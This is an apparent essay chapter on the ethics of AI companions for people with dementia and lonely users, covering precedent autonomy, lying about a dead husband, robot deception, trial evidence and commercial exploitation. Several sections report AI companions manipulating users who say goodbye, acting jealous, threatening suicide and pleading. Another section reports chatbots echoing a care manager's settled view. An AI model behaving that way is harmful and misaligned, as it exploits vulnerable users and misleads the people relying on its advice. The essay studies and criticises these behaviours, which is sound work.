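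*Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) explains Dworkin's reasoning. Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, which are interests in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from critical interests, which are interests in what makes a person's life genuinely better, such as friendship, achievement or living up to an ideal. People think it would be a mistake to ignore their critical interests. Judging these interests takes a sense of one's life as a whole, so when someone has lost that sense, Dworkin would look back to the views she held while she had it. He argued similarly about autonomy, which he valued because it lets people live by their own convictions. Someone who can no longer form convictions can still have a life that follows her earlier ones. Philosophers call this authority of earlier wishes precedent autonomy.

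The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser holds that patients' interests depend on their present physical and mental capacities. She thinks it is "nonsense" to claim that privacy and dignity, which matter to most people, affect the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairment. In her view, Margo's earlier document protects nothing that Margo can still care about.

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts many of Dworkin's ideas but disputes his claim that people with dementia can no longer generate critical interests. She argues that a person can value something without having a view of their whole life, as long as they can give some reason why it is good and recognise that such judgements are open to correction. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can do this, and Jaworska thinks others should then treat them like anyone else whose values have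 changed. In later work she required only the capacity to care about something in a sustained way.

Suppose Ruth used to say that she never wanted a machine for company, and now she delights in the device. For Dworkin, much depends on why she said it. If she had been a nurse for 40 years and thought that company from a machine was a humiliating pretence, the remark belongs to her idea of a good life, and her delight does not cancel it. If she said it after an hour on the phone to an automated booking line, it was a passing irritation, and she had never tried such a device. Dresser would let Ruth keep the device as long as she enjoys it. Jaworska would require more than enjoyment. If Ruth says that she likes telling it about her garden because nobody else remembers the roses, she is giving a reason, and others should treat that as her current view.

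In the other history, Ruth cared most about her visitors, but now she sends them away and talks to the device. Dresser's approach supports her refusal if the visitors quiz her and she feels ashamed of forgetting their names. But if she scowls when they arrive and is laughing ten minutes later, her refusal is a poor guide even to her present experience. Jaworska would ask why Ruth prefers the device, and "they tire me out" would be a good enough answer.

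Dworkin's view seems to favour the visitors, because friendship was central to Ruth's life, but it does not clearly favour visits that she hates. He also believed that nothing makes a person's life better, in the critical sense, unless she endorses its value at some level. If Ruth no longer values friendship at all, he has to explain how an hour of unwanted company can do her good. He could say that her earlier endorsement is enough, but Dresser denies this.

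Franklin-Hall finds a different weakness in both Dworkin and Jaworska. Both set a threshold and ignore a person's past values until she falls below it. He imagines a Ms Bell, who used to want her heirlooms to stay in the family and now happily gives them away to neighbours. On Jaworska's later view, the old wish is irrelevant as long as Ms Bell still cares about anything. The wish would therefore stop mattering when she is 85 and matter again at 88 if she then stops caring about anything. It seems odd that the importance of her old wish should depend on whether she still cares about something unrelated.

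His alternative, the Revision Model, considers each value separately. If a person can still understand what she used to value and why, but no longer values it, she has revised that value and her present view counts. If she can no longer understand it, she has not changed her mind, so the old value still counts alongside whatever she cares about now. Someone could therefore remind Ruth what Sunday lunch with her friends meant to her. If she understands and says she has had enough of it, her friends should accept that. If she doesn't understand, her old love of company still gives them a reason to keep coming.

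This view seems the most useful of the four for a care device, although its test is hard to carry out. The test requires reflection, which dementia damages, and the relative who runs it may be hoping for a particular answer. Franklin-Hall also limits his claim to what is good for the person and leaves aside the question of her right to run her own life.

Margo must either be treated or not, but Ruth can have both the device and her friends, and someone can change the arrangement next week if it goes badly. Ruth's present pleasure in the device is therefore a good enough reason to keep it despite what she once said, unless she rejected machines out of real conviction. Her old love of company is a good reason to keep inviting visitors and to switch the device off when they arrive, but a weak reason to make her sit through a visit while she protests.

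### Whether her husband is coming

Ruth's question about her husband is a request for reassurance, and each way of answering it has drawbacks. The Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, ran an inquiry into such questions with a panel of 21, including people with dementia. Its report, *What is Truth?* (Kirtley and Williamson, 2016), places a carer's possible responses on a spectrum: telling the whole truth, looking for another meaning, distracting, going along with the person's belief, and lying. It advises carers to start as close to the whole truth as they can and move along the spectrum only if the truth causes unnecessary distress. The Alzheimer's Society's *Is it okay to lie to someone with dementia?* gives families the same spectrum.

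The device could tell Ruth each time she asks that her husband died four years ago. The first time, this may be right. Ruth may half know it and want someone to confirm it, and the inquiry recognised that some painful feelings are a necessary part of well-being. But people with dementia often keep a feeling after they forget what caused it. Ruth could forget the news within minutes and remain sad without knowing why, then ask again and hear it as though for the first time. After ten answers, she would have been shocked ten times and still not know that he had died. A daughter would probably stop when she saw her mother's face, but a speaker on a table may not detect the distress.

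The device could tell a comforting lie and say that he is on his way. Human carers often tell such lies. *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* (Murray, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) reports 338 hours of observation on two English hospital wards for people with moderate to severe dementia. The lead researcher, who worked shifts as a nurse, recorded 250 untruths by 63 staff, counting anything short of the whole truth. When one patient kept asking for her mother, a healthcare assistant warmly told her that her mother was at home and fine. The patient was satisfied and did not ask again.

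Other lies failed. In one case, a nurse brusquely told a patient that her daughter had phoned to say she must take her painkillers, and the patient later spat them out. Murray and colleagues concluded that the response to blatant lies (those staff tell unprompted) depended far more on how and why staff told them than on their content. This is a difficulty for a device, which can imitate a kind tone but may not detect when the tone is wrong.

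The lie could also make Ruth's situation worse. If she believes that her husband will be home at six, she may wait by the window, refuse to go to bed and send her visitors away. Unlike a healthcare assistant's claim that someone's mother is at home, this lie gives Ruth a time to expect someone, and the device would have to respond when he didn't arrive.

The device could redirect her by playing a song she likes or suggesting a cup of tea. This avoids a false statement and is often kind. It works badly if she has a reason for asking that the song or tea doesn't address, such as hunger, pain, or fear because it is getting dark and the house is quiet.

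The device could respond to the feeling behind Ruth's question by saying that she seems to be missing him and asking what he was like. Kirtley and Williamson place looking for another meaning next to telling the whole truth, and they found that beliefs like Ruth's often express an unmet need or come from using old memories to make sense of the present. A carer would learn something from knowing that she asks twenty questions a day, most of them after four in the afternoon. But Ruth may ask again whether he is coming. Answering "Not today" would be true but misleading, because it suggests that he might come tomorrow. Murray and colleagues would count it as a lie. In the inquiry's terms it is an untruth, which the panel distinguished from a blatant lie that a carer initiates.

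For most of Ruth's questions, it is probably best to answer the feeling first and add "not today" if she presses. If she asks outright whether he is dead, she is asking for the truth, and a person ought to be with her when she hears it. People with memory problems seem to want something like this. For *To Lie or Not to Lie*, Casey, Lynch and colleagues (2020) held focus groups with 14 of them and 18 carers. Everyone rejected lying with the intention to deceive, though they accepted a "good lie" or "white lie" in some circumstances.

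Whether a device should ever go as far as lying is harder to settle. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) notes that a robot which fully emulated a human carer would sometimes deceive the people in its care. Language models may already lean towards accepting such lies. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) records an answer from GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, to a case almost identical to Ruth's, involving a lie to a mother with late-stage dementia about her husband's death. The answer described the lie as largely defensible as a compassionate exception.

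Hospital staff made up their blatant lies on the spot, for a patient in front of them, and none of the lies was part of a care plan. A device's lies would all be planned in a sense, because its developer would have chosen how it handles such questions, perhaps for thousands of people the developer has never met. That makes them easier to inspect but less suited to each person. The inquiry advised carers to keep their responses consistent and record what works. A device could do both well if named people had first agreed on what it should tell Ruth. Without that agreement it should stop short of lying, partly because her daughter may have told her the truth that morning.

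### Whether the comfort rests on a deception

A device can deceive Ruth about itself even if it never lies about her husband. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, argue that this deception makes robot companionship for older people unethical. A robot cannot care about anyone, so if Ruth feels cared for, it is usually because she believes, consciously or not, that the robot has feelings it lacks. They think this is bad for her because most people want to have friends, not just to believe they do. They compare it to living a delightful but illusory life in a virtual-reality machine, which most of us would refuse to do. Intending to deceive her in this way, even to make her happy, also treats her as an object to manage.

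One reply is that many people with dementia are not deceived, or not consistently. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies with 558 participants and found that people's beliefs about the robots shifted. One man sang to PARO, a robot seal, and told it that he loved it, then remarked that he could feel its batteries and that it was "not dead yet". Some people with mild dementia knew that PARO was a robot but chose to treat it as a real seal, much as a theatre audience goes along with a play.

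Sparrow and Sparrow anticipated part of this. They accept that people can enjoy a robot without delusion, but they compare this to enjoying an interesting view from the window, which is pleasant but a poor substitute for human contact. They also count unconscious responses as delusions, so someone who knows the robot runs on batteries may still count as deluded. That seems too strict, because people also respond unconsciously to characters in novels.

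Other participants were plainly deceived, and staff or researchers sometimes contributed to the deception. In five of the 13 studies that recorded what they said during sessions, they kept up the illusion, for example by telling a man that PARO liked him. In eight, they explained truthfully what the robot was, at least some of the time. No study reported telling participants afterwards what they had been interacting with.

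The comparison with the virtual-reality machine also depends on whether the earlier or the present self's wishes should count, because it appeals to a wish for real friends and not just the feeling of having them. If Ruth can no longer grasp the difference, Dresser would say that the illusion does her no harm, while Dworkin would say that it may still spoil the life she wanted. The Sparrows' argument is therefore strongest for people who still understand the difference, who are also the easiest people to tell the truth.

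*We Need To Talk About Deception* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2021) focuses on the harms of robot deception, such as misplaced trust and the use of robots to look after vulnerable people. On that approach, there is little objection to a robot cat that soothes Ruth for an hour, but it is a serious problem if a device persuades her family that she has enough company.

Guidance that permits nurses an occasional untruth rejects deception built into the surroundings. Kirtley and Williamson advise against "environmental lies", such as a painted shop front in a care home, and reserve blatant lies for extreme cases. A device designed to tell every user that it missed them is closer to the painted shop front than to a nurse's white lie, which weakens the argument from defenders of care robots that a machine need not be more honest than nurses are. A developer could remove claims that the device missed the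 user and keep the conversation, music and reminders.

Sparrow and Sparrow also make an argument that does not depend on deception. For some frail people, the cleaner or the person who helps them wash is their only regular human contact. The Sparrows expect care homes under financial pressure to replace staff with robots, whatever the designers intend. They therefore propose asking older people themselves through a deliberative poll, in which a representative group questions experts for and against before deciding. The poll should include realistic alternatives, such as human care for fewer hours, rather than only a choice between a robot and nobody. The Sparrows predicted that older people would reject most of the proposed uses. They also thought that no robot at the time could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. Companion AI now can, so a poll held today might have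 a different result.

### What trials of companion robots have found

For years the main evidence on companion robots in dementia came from studies of PARO, a robot that looks like a baby harp seal. It moves its head and flippers and responds to touch and sound, but does not talk. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) ran a cluster-randomized trial with 415 residents of 28 Australian care homes, assigning whole homes at random to one of three groups. In the first group, residents spent 15 minutes alone with PARO three times a week for ten weeks. In the second, they had the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and in the third they received their usual care. The researchers filmed the residents and coded their behavior.

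The table gives the differences after ten weeks in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small. "None" means that the trial detected no difference.

| Outcome | PARO against switched-off seal | PARO against usual care | Switched-off seal against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 more | not applicable | not applicable |
| Talking to the seal | 0.29 more | not applicable | not applicable |
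| Pleasure | none | 0.20 more | none |
| Neutral expression | none | 0.18 less | 0.20 less |
| Agitation on film | none | 0.12 less | none |
| Agitation, rated by staff | none | none | none |

The robotics held people's attention, but the trial did not show that they improved mood or agitation more than a soft toy did. The staff ratings covered the previous two weeks, so any calming effect may not have lasted beyond the sessions. PARO was also associated with slightly more anger than usual care in the first and fifth weeks, though not in the tenth. This could be chance, given the many comparisons, but some people don't want a robotic seal.

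*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* found 34 randomized trials of care robots published between 2015 and 2024. PARO was used in 11 of them and humanoid robots in 16. Fourteen of the 34 trials involved older adults with dementia or milder cognitive impairment.

Evidence on devices more like Ruth's is thinner. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. Isolation, loneliness and depression changed significantly more favourably in that half. Some groups of users had lower loneliness scores after using Hyodol, another companion robot, but the changes were not statistically significant. In a study of a robot that ran on a language model, 17 people in London and eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka liked the idea of its company but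 worried about slow replies, shallow conversation, privacy and whether it would replace people.

Some of the larger effects are on memory and thinking. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* (2026) reports a randomized trial of the PIO robot with 66 people who had mild to moderate dementia. Their scores on a standard cognitive test rose by 3.9 points, while the control group's barely changed. In another trial, memory training with a humanoid robot only matched usual care. A gain in test scores would be a reason to offer Ruth training, but it would not settle whether she should have the device for company.

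ElliQ has been in far more homes than most of these robots, but the figures on it come from interested parties. New York State's Office for the Aging, which buys the devices for residents, published a figure of 95% in 2023. The manufacturer's figure for Washington was also 95%, and neither figure had a comparison group.

Researchers have reported cases of people becoming attached to robot pets and distressed when they are removed, but have rarely measured either. Wang and colleagues describe a person who screamed and went looking for a robot dog when staff took it away to clean it and change its battery. Several residents believed that a robot cat was their own, and some became distressed when it meowed and they could not work out what it needed. The researcher Wei Qi Koh told AusDoc, an Australian medical news site, that people have thought robot pets were dead when the batteries ran out.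 These cases do not show how common such distress is, but they suggest that a care home should plan for flat batteries and the end of a trial before it hands the robot over, and that studies should record what happens when the robot is taken away.

### Who speaks for Ruth

Suppose Ruth's daughter wants the device gone because her mother always despised such things. The care home wants to keep it because Ruth is calmer in the evenings and asks the staff fewer questions. The device's records contain hours of cheerful conversation. Each of these is some evidence of what Ruth wants, but each comes from a party with its own interests. The daughter may find it painful to watch her mother confide in a machine, the home saves staff time, and the manufacturer keeps a customer.

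In England and Wales a relative has no automatic right to decide for an adult. If Ruth can make this decision with help, she makes it herself. If she can't, it falls to whoever has legal authority, which could be an attorney she appointed while she had capacity or a deputy a court appointed later. If there is neither, a professional may have to decide, as Cheshire East Council's guide *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains. Whoever decides must consider her past and present wishes, take account of the people close to her and avoid being overly restrictive. If they cannot agree, the Court of Protection can settle it.

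The daughter's evidence is strongest on what her mother used to value and why, and the staff's on how Ruth is now. An attorney could ask the daughter exactly what her mother said and in what circumstances, and ask the staff how Ruth behaves on days without the device. The attorney would learn more from comparing a fortnight with the device to a fortnight without it than from either side's convictions.

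The device should not act as Ruth's representative. Its records could help, for example by showing that she asks for her husband mostly at dusk. But they measure use, which may differ from enjoyment, and they contain nothing about the friend who stopped visiting. Someone applying a "best interpretation" standard might be tempted to treat thousands of logged exchanges as the best account of Ruth's preferences, although the company that logged them profits if she keeps talking.

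Staff may also ask a general-purpose chatbot for advice, and how they phrase the question affects the answer. In *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, Kolb (2026) asked four models about fake bus stops, which some care homes install so that residents who want to leave will sit and wait for a bus that never comes. German guidance permits such measures only case by case, when nothing else suitable is available and the main aim is not to relieve staff. Kolb used five phrasings, from a neutral question to a request for help from an experienced ward manager whose team already favoured the bus stops. Claude Sonnet 4.6, itself one of the four models, scored each answer out of seven for points such as naming the deception and suggesting honest alternatives.

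| Model | Neutral question | Ward manager's request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Large | 6.0 | 0.2 |

Part of the drop may come from the change in the question, because someone who asks for help installing a bus stop has not asked whether it is a good idea. The study also covers only one scenario, with five answers per model to each wording, and newer models have since replaced some of those tested. Still, a manager who has already decided is the person who most needs to hear the objections, and these models gave her fewer of them. If the home consulted one about Ruth's device, the model could easily just reword the opinion the home already held.

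Ruth has a daughter who can object, but some people have no family or friends to consult. For them, the law in England and Wales requires an independent advocate when the decision concerns serious medical treatment or a long-term move into care, but not when it concerns the choice of a companion device. If a resident has no visitors, the only people who consider whether the device suits her may be the staff whose work it reduces and the company that supplies it.

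## Exploiting a vulnerable user

The company that supplies Ruth's device benefits if she keeps talking to it, and the company behind Mira's companion benefits if she can't stop. So far, the doubts about their wishes have been about how attached one woman is and how well the other can still decide. The company's role can also raise doubts. If a company helped create a wish and makes money by granting it, "she asked for it" may be a poor excuse, even if the woman's judgement is sound.

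### Kinds of vulnerability

The philosophers Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds sort vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a human body and human needs, including the need for company. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances, such as Daniel's move to a city where he knows nobody. Situational vulnerability is pathogenic when it comes from injustice, a bad relationship, or an attempt to help that leaves someone more exposed than before. If Mira's companion relieves her loneliness but leaves her terrified of losing the companion, she has acquired a pathogenic vulnerability.

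A person can be vulnerable in several ways at once. Ruth's dementia makes her inherently vulnerable, and having few visitors adds to her vulnerability. If her care home treats the device as a reason to spend less time with her, the home creates a pathogenic vulnerability that it could quickly remove.

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that people have a special duty to protect those who are particularly vulnerable to their actions, even without a promise or contract. A company that can change or delete Mira's companion overnight therefore owes her more than it owes someone who tried the app once. Goodin thought dependence was most open to exploitation when the dependent person badly needs something, can get it from only one source, and has no say over whether that source provides it. Mira fits this closely, because no rival product has her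 companion's memories of her.

But Goodin's principle does not settle what would protect her. Granting her request might deepen her dependence and refusing it might hurt her, so the company has a duty to consider both risks.

### How a satisfied user can be exploited

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. Wood's *Exploitation* (1995) instead defines it as making use of a person by taking advantage of a vulnerability, and argues that this is typically wrong but not wrong by definition. For example, a chess player who exploits a gap in an opponent's defence does nothing wrong.

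The philosopher Alan Wertheimer showed that people can be exploited even when they consent and are not harmed. Suppose a hiker is lost in the desert and a passer-by offers her a bottle of water for $1,000. She understands the offer, accepts it and is glad she did, since she values her life at far more than $1,000. Both of them gain, and she gains more than he does. Most people would still say that he exploited her. She is worse off than she would have been with a fair deal, and she consented because the alternative was dying of thirst, so her consent doesn't show that the deal was fair.

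The same comparison applies to companions. Suppose that, on some scale of well-being, Mira's week is worth 3 with no companion, 4 with the one she has and 6 with one that let her go to bed when she wanted to. She could truthfully say that her companion helps her, and the company could still be exploiting her. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) similarly counts a companion as harmful if someone is worse off overall than they would be either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. User satisfaction, which companies like to report, mostly helps to compare having the companion with having none.

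A fair deal is harder to define. For ordinary goods, Wertheimer took the fair price to be the one in a competitive market where nobody is under special pressure or short of information. That works fairly well for water, but much of what Mira gives her companion is time, attention and attachment, which have no market price. It is more useful to ask whether she would accept the way the product treats her if she understood it and could easily get the same companionship elsewhere.

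### The provider's part in the wish

The argument against the provider has three premises and a modest conclusion.

1. The provider gains from the user's dependence.
2. The provider caused that dependence, or could foresee it and went ahead.
3. Nobody can excuse their conduct by pointing to a request that they produced for their own gain.
4. The user's request therefore does not excuse the provider.

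This removes only one defence. The company might still be right to grant Mira's wish, perhaps because refusing would distress her, but it would have to give that as its reason. English courts treat some gifts in a similar way. If a client makes a large gift to her solicitor, the court presumes that he influenced her, and he has to show that she decided freely, usually by proving that she had independent advice. She may have wanted to give him the money, but the burden falls on him because he had the influence and received the benefit. A companion company could try to meet a similar burden by showing that users still want the same things after a month with a version that never claims to need them.

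The second premise is too loose, because foreseeing that people will want more of something doesn't make providing it exploitative. A baker can foresee that good bread will bring people back, and Daniel may want another hour simply because his companion is good at conversation. The premise becomes plausible if it is limited to cases where the provider produces the wish by taking advantage of a weakness, or by means the user would object to if she knew about them. The trial of relationship-seeking AI by Kirk and colleagues gives this narrower premise some support, because the warmer models left people sadder to part from them without any detectable benefit to their emotional or social health.

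Bhargava and Velasquez, in *Ethics of the Attention Economy* (2021), make a related case against social media companies. Building on Wood's account, they hold that exploitation is wrong when it takes advantage of someone's vulnerability, serves the exploiter's ends and disrespects the person. They identify two vulnerabilities. The platform creates a craving in users, which the company then profits from as a drug dealer profits from addiction. Users also cannot avoid the internet, so someone who has given up social media keeps seeing reminders of it at work.

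The platforms are disrespectful partly because their algorithms learn from each person's behaviour what keeps that person online, so users supply the means of their own addiction. Paternalism insults people by implying that they don't know what is good for them, but Bhargava and Velasquez think it is a worse insult to treat someone's good as though it did not matter, as these platforms do. Anyone who thinks it demeaning to refuse Mira for her own sake should therefore find it more demeaning to keep her attached for the company's sake. The argument applies even if no one at the company meant to addict her, because it concerns what the design does.

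Companions fit parts of this account well. A companion that remembers what Mira has confided can appeal to her more effectively the longer she uses it. It matters less that the internet is unavoidable, since few people need a companion app for their job. It matters more for someone whose companion is a general-purpose chatbot that she also uses at work, because she encounters it every workday even if she is trying to stay away from it.

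The evidence of harm is also weaker for companions than for social media. Bhargava and Velasquez could cite experiments in which people who gave up social media became less depressed, but the evidence against heavy companion use is still mainly correlational. Their charge of *harmful* exploitation is therefore unproven for companions. Wertheimer's kind of exploitation, in which the user gains but gets less than she should, does not require proof of harm.

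### What companions reply to a goodbye

A company that defends long conversations because users want them should be just as willing to let users leave when they say goodbye, since a goodbye expresses an engagement preference too. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested whether popular apps do this.

Users said goodbye in 23% of conversations on Cleverbot and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. The share rose with the length of the conversation and passed half in the longest ones. An app can therefore detect when a user is signing off, and the most engaged users give this signal most often.

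The researchers then audited six apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged the companions' replies and found emotional manipulation in 59% of them on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose). The average was 37.4% without Flourish, or about 31% with it. The most common manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the companion, demanded an answer or described the companion grabbing the user by the arm.

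The audit shows what the apps did in 2025 but not why. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers wrote such behaviour into the apps' instructions, whether it emerged from training, and whether designers know how common it is. On three of the apps, they picked popular characters at random. Users create Character.AI's characters, so some possessive replies may have come from characters written to be possessive. A company that promotes such a character still bears some responsibility for it, even if it did not plan the reply.

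The researchers tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4, and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative lines from the audit, and the participant could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of these replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table gives the averages.

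| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Describes holding the user back | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that it is too soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

The largest effect De Freitas and colleagues report is a 14-fold increase in messages, which is accurate but sounds more dramatic than three extra messages and 80 extra seconds. The reasons people stayed are more troubling than the time they lost. They didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than people who got a neutral goodbye. The hint made them curious, the more forceful replies made some of them angry enough to argue, and many stayed out of politeness. In a sample of conversations that continued,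 about three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and some tried to comfort the chatbot as they did so.

These participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes, and the researchers told them when to say goodbye. Real users may be much more attached. About half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Guilt did not explain why anyone stayed in the experiment, but it could well matter to someone who has been with a companion for a year. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who was afraid of what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to her.

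The hint kept people longest, and it made them no more inclined to quit the app than a neutral goodbye did. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would therefore drop the pleading and keep the hint. Users have some defence. *The Prompt*, a 2026 summary of the research from the HBS AI Institute, reports that curiosity had less effect on people who perceived an intent to manipulate. A minute and a half is a small loss, but the hint is harder to excuse than a television cliffhanger. The user had just asked to leave, and Jessie's line was a fixed text with no particular secret behind it.

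### Pressure over months

The interviews in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* show what such pressure can look like in a longer relationship. The 16 participants had begun romances with AI companions when they were 18 to 25, and most shared extracts from their chats. One told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he reassured it. Another participant decided to delete her companion after an exam, and its farewell made her doubt the decision.

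Some companions competed with the people in a user's life. When one woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how much it meant to her and promised that it always would. Another woman's companion acted so jealous of her boyfriend that she began calling him her best friend. While she was visiting him, it sent notifications asking why she was with someone else. In the worst case, a companion threatened suicide when a user wanted to break up. Another user had created that companion and based it on a mentally ill character from a book.

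A companion could also make its user work for its affection. One acted angry and blocked its user during quarrels, and she had to win it back. The app allowed a fixed number of free messages a day, which she used up quickly while arguing, and then she had to pay. She could sincerely say she wanted to make up with the companion, but the product had started the quarrel and the company was charging her for the messages she needed to resolve it.

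With only sixteen participants, some recruited because they had posted publicly about their relationships, the study cannot show how common any of this is. It concludes that these systems are "designed" to hold on to users, but its interviews and chat extracts show only how the systems behaved, and a model can also pick up jealous dialogue from fiction. Several participants used general-purpose systems, including the man whose ChatGPT-based companion expressed fear that he would stop talking to it. So a companion may plead even if no company intended it to, though a company that learns of the pleading and does nothing to stop it is harder to excuse.

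### Selling intimacy

*Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) starts with how companies make money from AI companions, rather than with the conversations. It adapts the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises a good life but stands in the way of it. A lonely person uses an AI companion for relief, but the company earns more the longer that person needs it. The paper calls this the engagement–wellbeing paradox.

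Muldoon and Parke's examples include Replika adverts that they read as aimed at lonely men and at people with childhood trauma. They also describe companions that sent users a voice message they had to pay to hear, along with a note about how intimate it felt to send one. The company is then selling what looks like affection, at a moment it has chosen. Muldoon and Parke add that many companions draw on old stereotypes of women as endlessly available and undemanding, and that subscription tiers charge more for each further degree of intimacy. They also blame the decline of public mental health care and community services for creating the need for companions, so part of Daniel's vulnerability may come from political choices made long before he opened the app.

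Muldoon and Parke's argument is about incentives, so it shows what a company has reason to do, not what happens to its users. They accept that companions may relieve loneliness and that these dynamics don't affect everyone. They also leave out general-purpose chatbots because the financial incentives differ, although most people who use AI for company use those. Their best point is that the company can change a companion's personality, features or price without asking the user, who has disclosed a great deal and has no equivalent alternative. Goodin would recognise this as dependence that invites exploitation.

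Muldoon and Parke cite an investment firm's estimate that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use, and that advertising could raise this fivefold. At the present rate, someone who talked for 47 minutes a day, the average among the social users Sahandi and Banks studied, would bring in less than nine dollars a year. An extra hour with Daniel earns the company almost nothing by itself, so the incentive comes from millions of such hours, and presumably from a minority of users who spend far more than the average.

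### Three ways to pay for a companion

How far the argument against the provider applies depends on how the provider makes its money. Suppose first that a charity supplies Ruth's device for free. The charity makes no profit when she talks, so the first premise mostly fails. It still holds in part, because the charity may need impressive usage figures for its next grant and the care home saves staff time. Goodin's duty applies in full, because it rests on how much Ruth's welfare depends on the charity, whether or not the charity gains.

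Suppose that Daniel pays a flat monthly fee. Bhargava and Velasquez observe that a streaming service doesn't need its subscribers to watch, as long as they renew. A companion company has even less reason to want long conversations, because it pays for the computing power behind every reply. If Daniel asks for another hour, the company is probably not exploiting him by agreeing. It does have an incentive to exploit him when he considers cancelling. If the companion then begged him to stay, it would be exploiting his attachment, and his decision to renew would be poor evidence of what he wanted.

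Finally, suppose Mira pays per message. The company then earns money each time she asks for reassurance, so it will earn more from a companion that leaves her slightly insecure than from one that leaves her content. If the companion also provokes the insecurity, all three premises hold, and the company cannot defend itself by pointing out that she asked for reassurance. Advertising creates a similar incentive, since users see more adverts the longer they spend in the app.

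The audit only partly fits this ranking. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which carried adverts, had the highest rates of manipulative farewells, but Chai also carried adverts and had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. Replika sells subscriptions, and nearly a third of its replies were manipulative, though it also sold premium extras and so was not a pure flat-fee service. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of the business model from the effects of their other differences. A flat fee removes one reason to manipulate users, but someone still has to check what the companion says to them.

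### Should the user bear the cost?

A business can profit from people's needs without exploiting them, as bakers do from hunger and undertakers from grief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who forgot her lunch and will therefore pay more than usual for a sandwich. The seller profits from her hunger but does her no wrong, whereas someone who demands $100,000 to rescue a drowning person plainly does wrong. An undertaker can sell a widow a coffin without exploiting her, but he does exploit her if he hints that a cheap one would show she had not loved her husband. He has then added to the pressure she was under so that she will accept terms she would otherwise have refused. By this test, selling a lonely man a subscription is ordinary trade, but telling him that his companion will suffer if he logs off is exploitation.

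A more serious reply is that if the company is at fault, it should change the product rather than refuse the user's wish. This seems largely right. Exploitation is a complaint about the provider's conduct, and it does not follow that Mira should be denied what she asked for. If her companion has told her for months that it would be lost without her, and then refuses to promise that she is its only one, the company's misconduct harms her a second time. The company should first stop the pleading, let her leave without protest and tell her what it has changed. Her wish may then fade without anyone having overridden it. If it persists, the company's past behaviour is no longer much of a reason to refuse her, though the company may owe her help if she wants to use the companion less.

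This reply does not hold when granting the wish would continue the exploitation. Suppose the company offered Mira exclusivity as a premium feature at $30 a month. It should stop selling the feature even if she is eager to buy, because it should not profit further from a need it cultivated. That reason applies even if her judgement is sound. Seana Shiffrin similarly argues that courts may refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts because they need not assist exploitation.

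The strongest objection appeals to the interests of lonely users. If Daniel benefits from his companion, closing it down because others find the trade distasteful deprives him of that benefit and gives him nothing in return. Wertheimer made this point about exploitation in general. If it is permissible to offer someone no deal, it is puzzling how offering a deal that both sides want, and that leaves both better off, could be worse. He also distinguished whether exploitation is wrong from whether outsiders should stop it. For example, driving away the water-seller prevents an injustice but leaves the hiker thirsty.

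This is a strong objection to bans but a much weaker one to better design. Bhargava and Velasquez argue that social media could provide most of its benefits without its addictive features, and companions could surely do the same without some of theirs. An app can make someone feel heard and then end the conversation. But if designers removed the warmth as well, lonely users would lose some of their relief. A redesigned companion might also earn less, and the company might respond by raising its price or closing the service. Daniel would then lose it anyway, unless a public body or a charity paid for one whose funding did not depend on keeping him talking.

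## Care ethics and the duties of a carer's role

A ban on exploitation settles little about what a provider owes Mira. Even if the company charged her a flat fee and removed every line in which her companion begs her to stay, the companion would still have to answer when she asked to be its only one. People who look after others face requests like hers all the time. Philosophers of care have written about how to answer them, and nurses, befrienders and therapists have working rules.

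### What care involves

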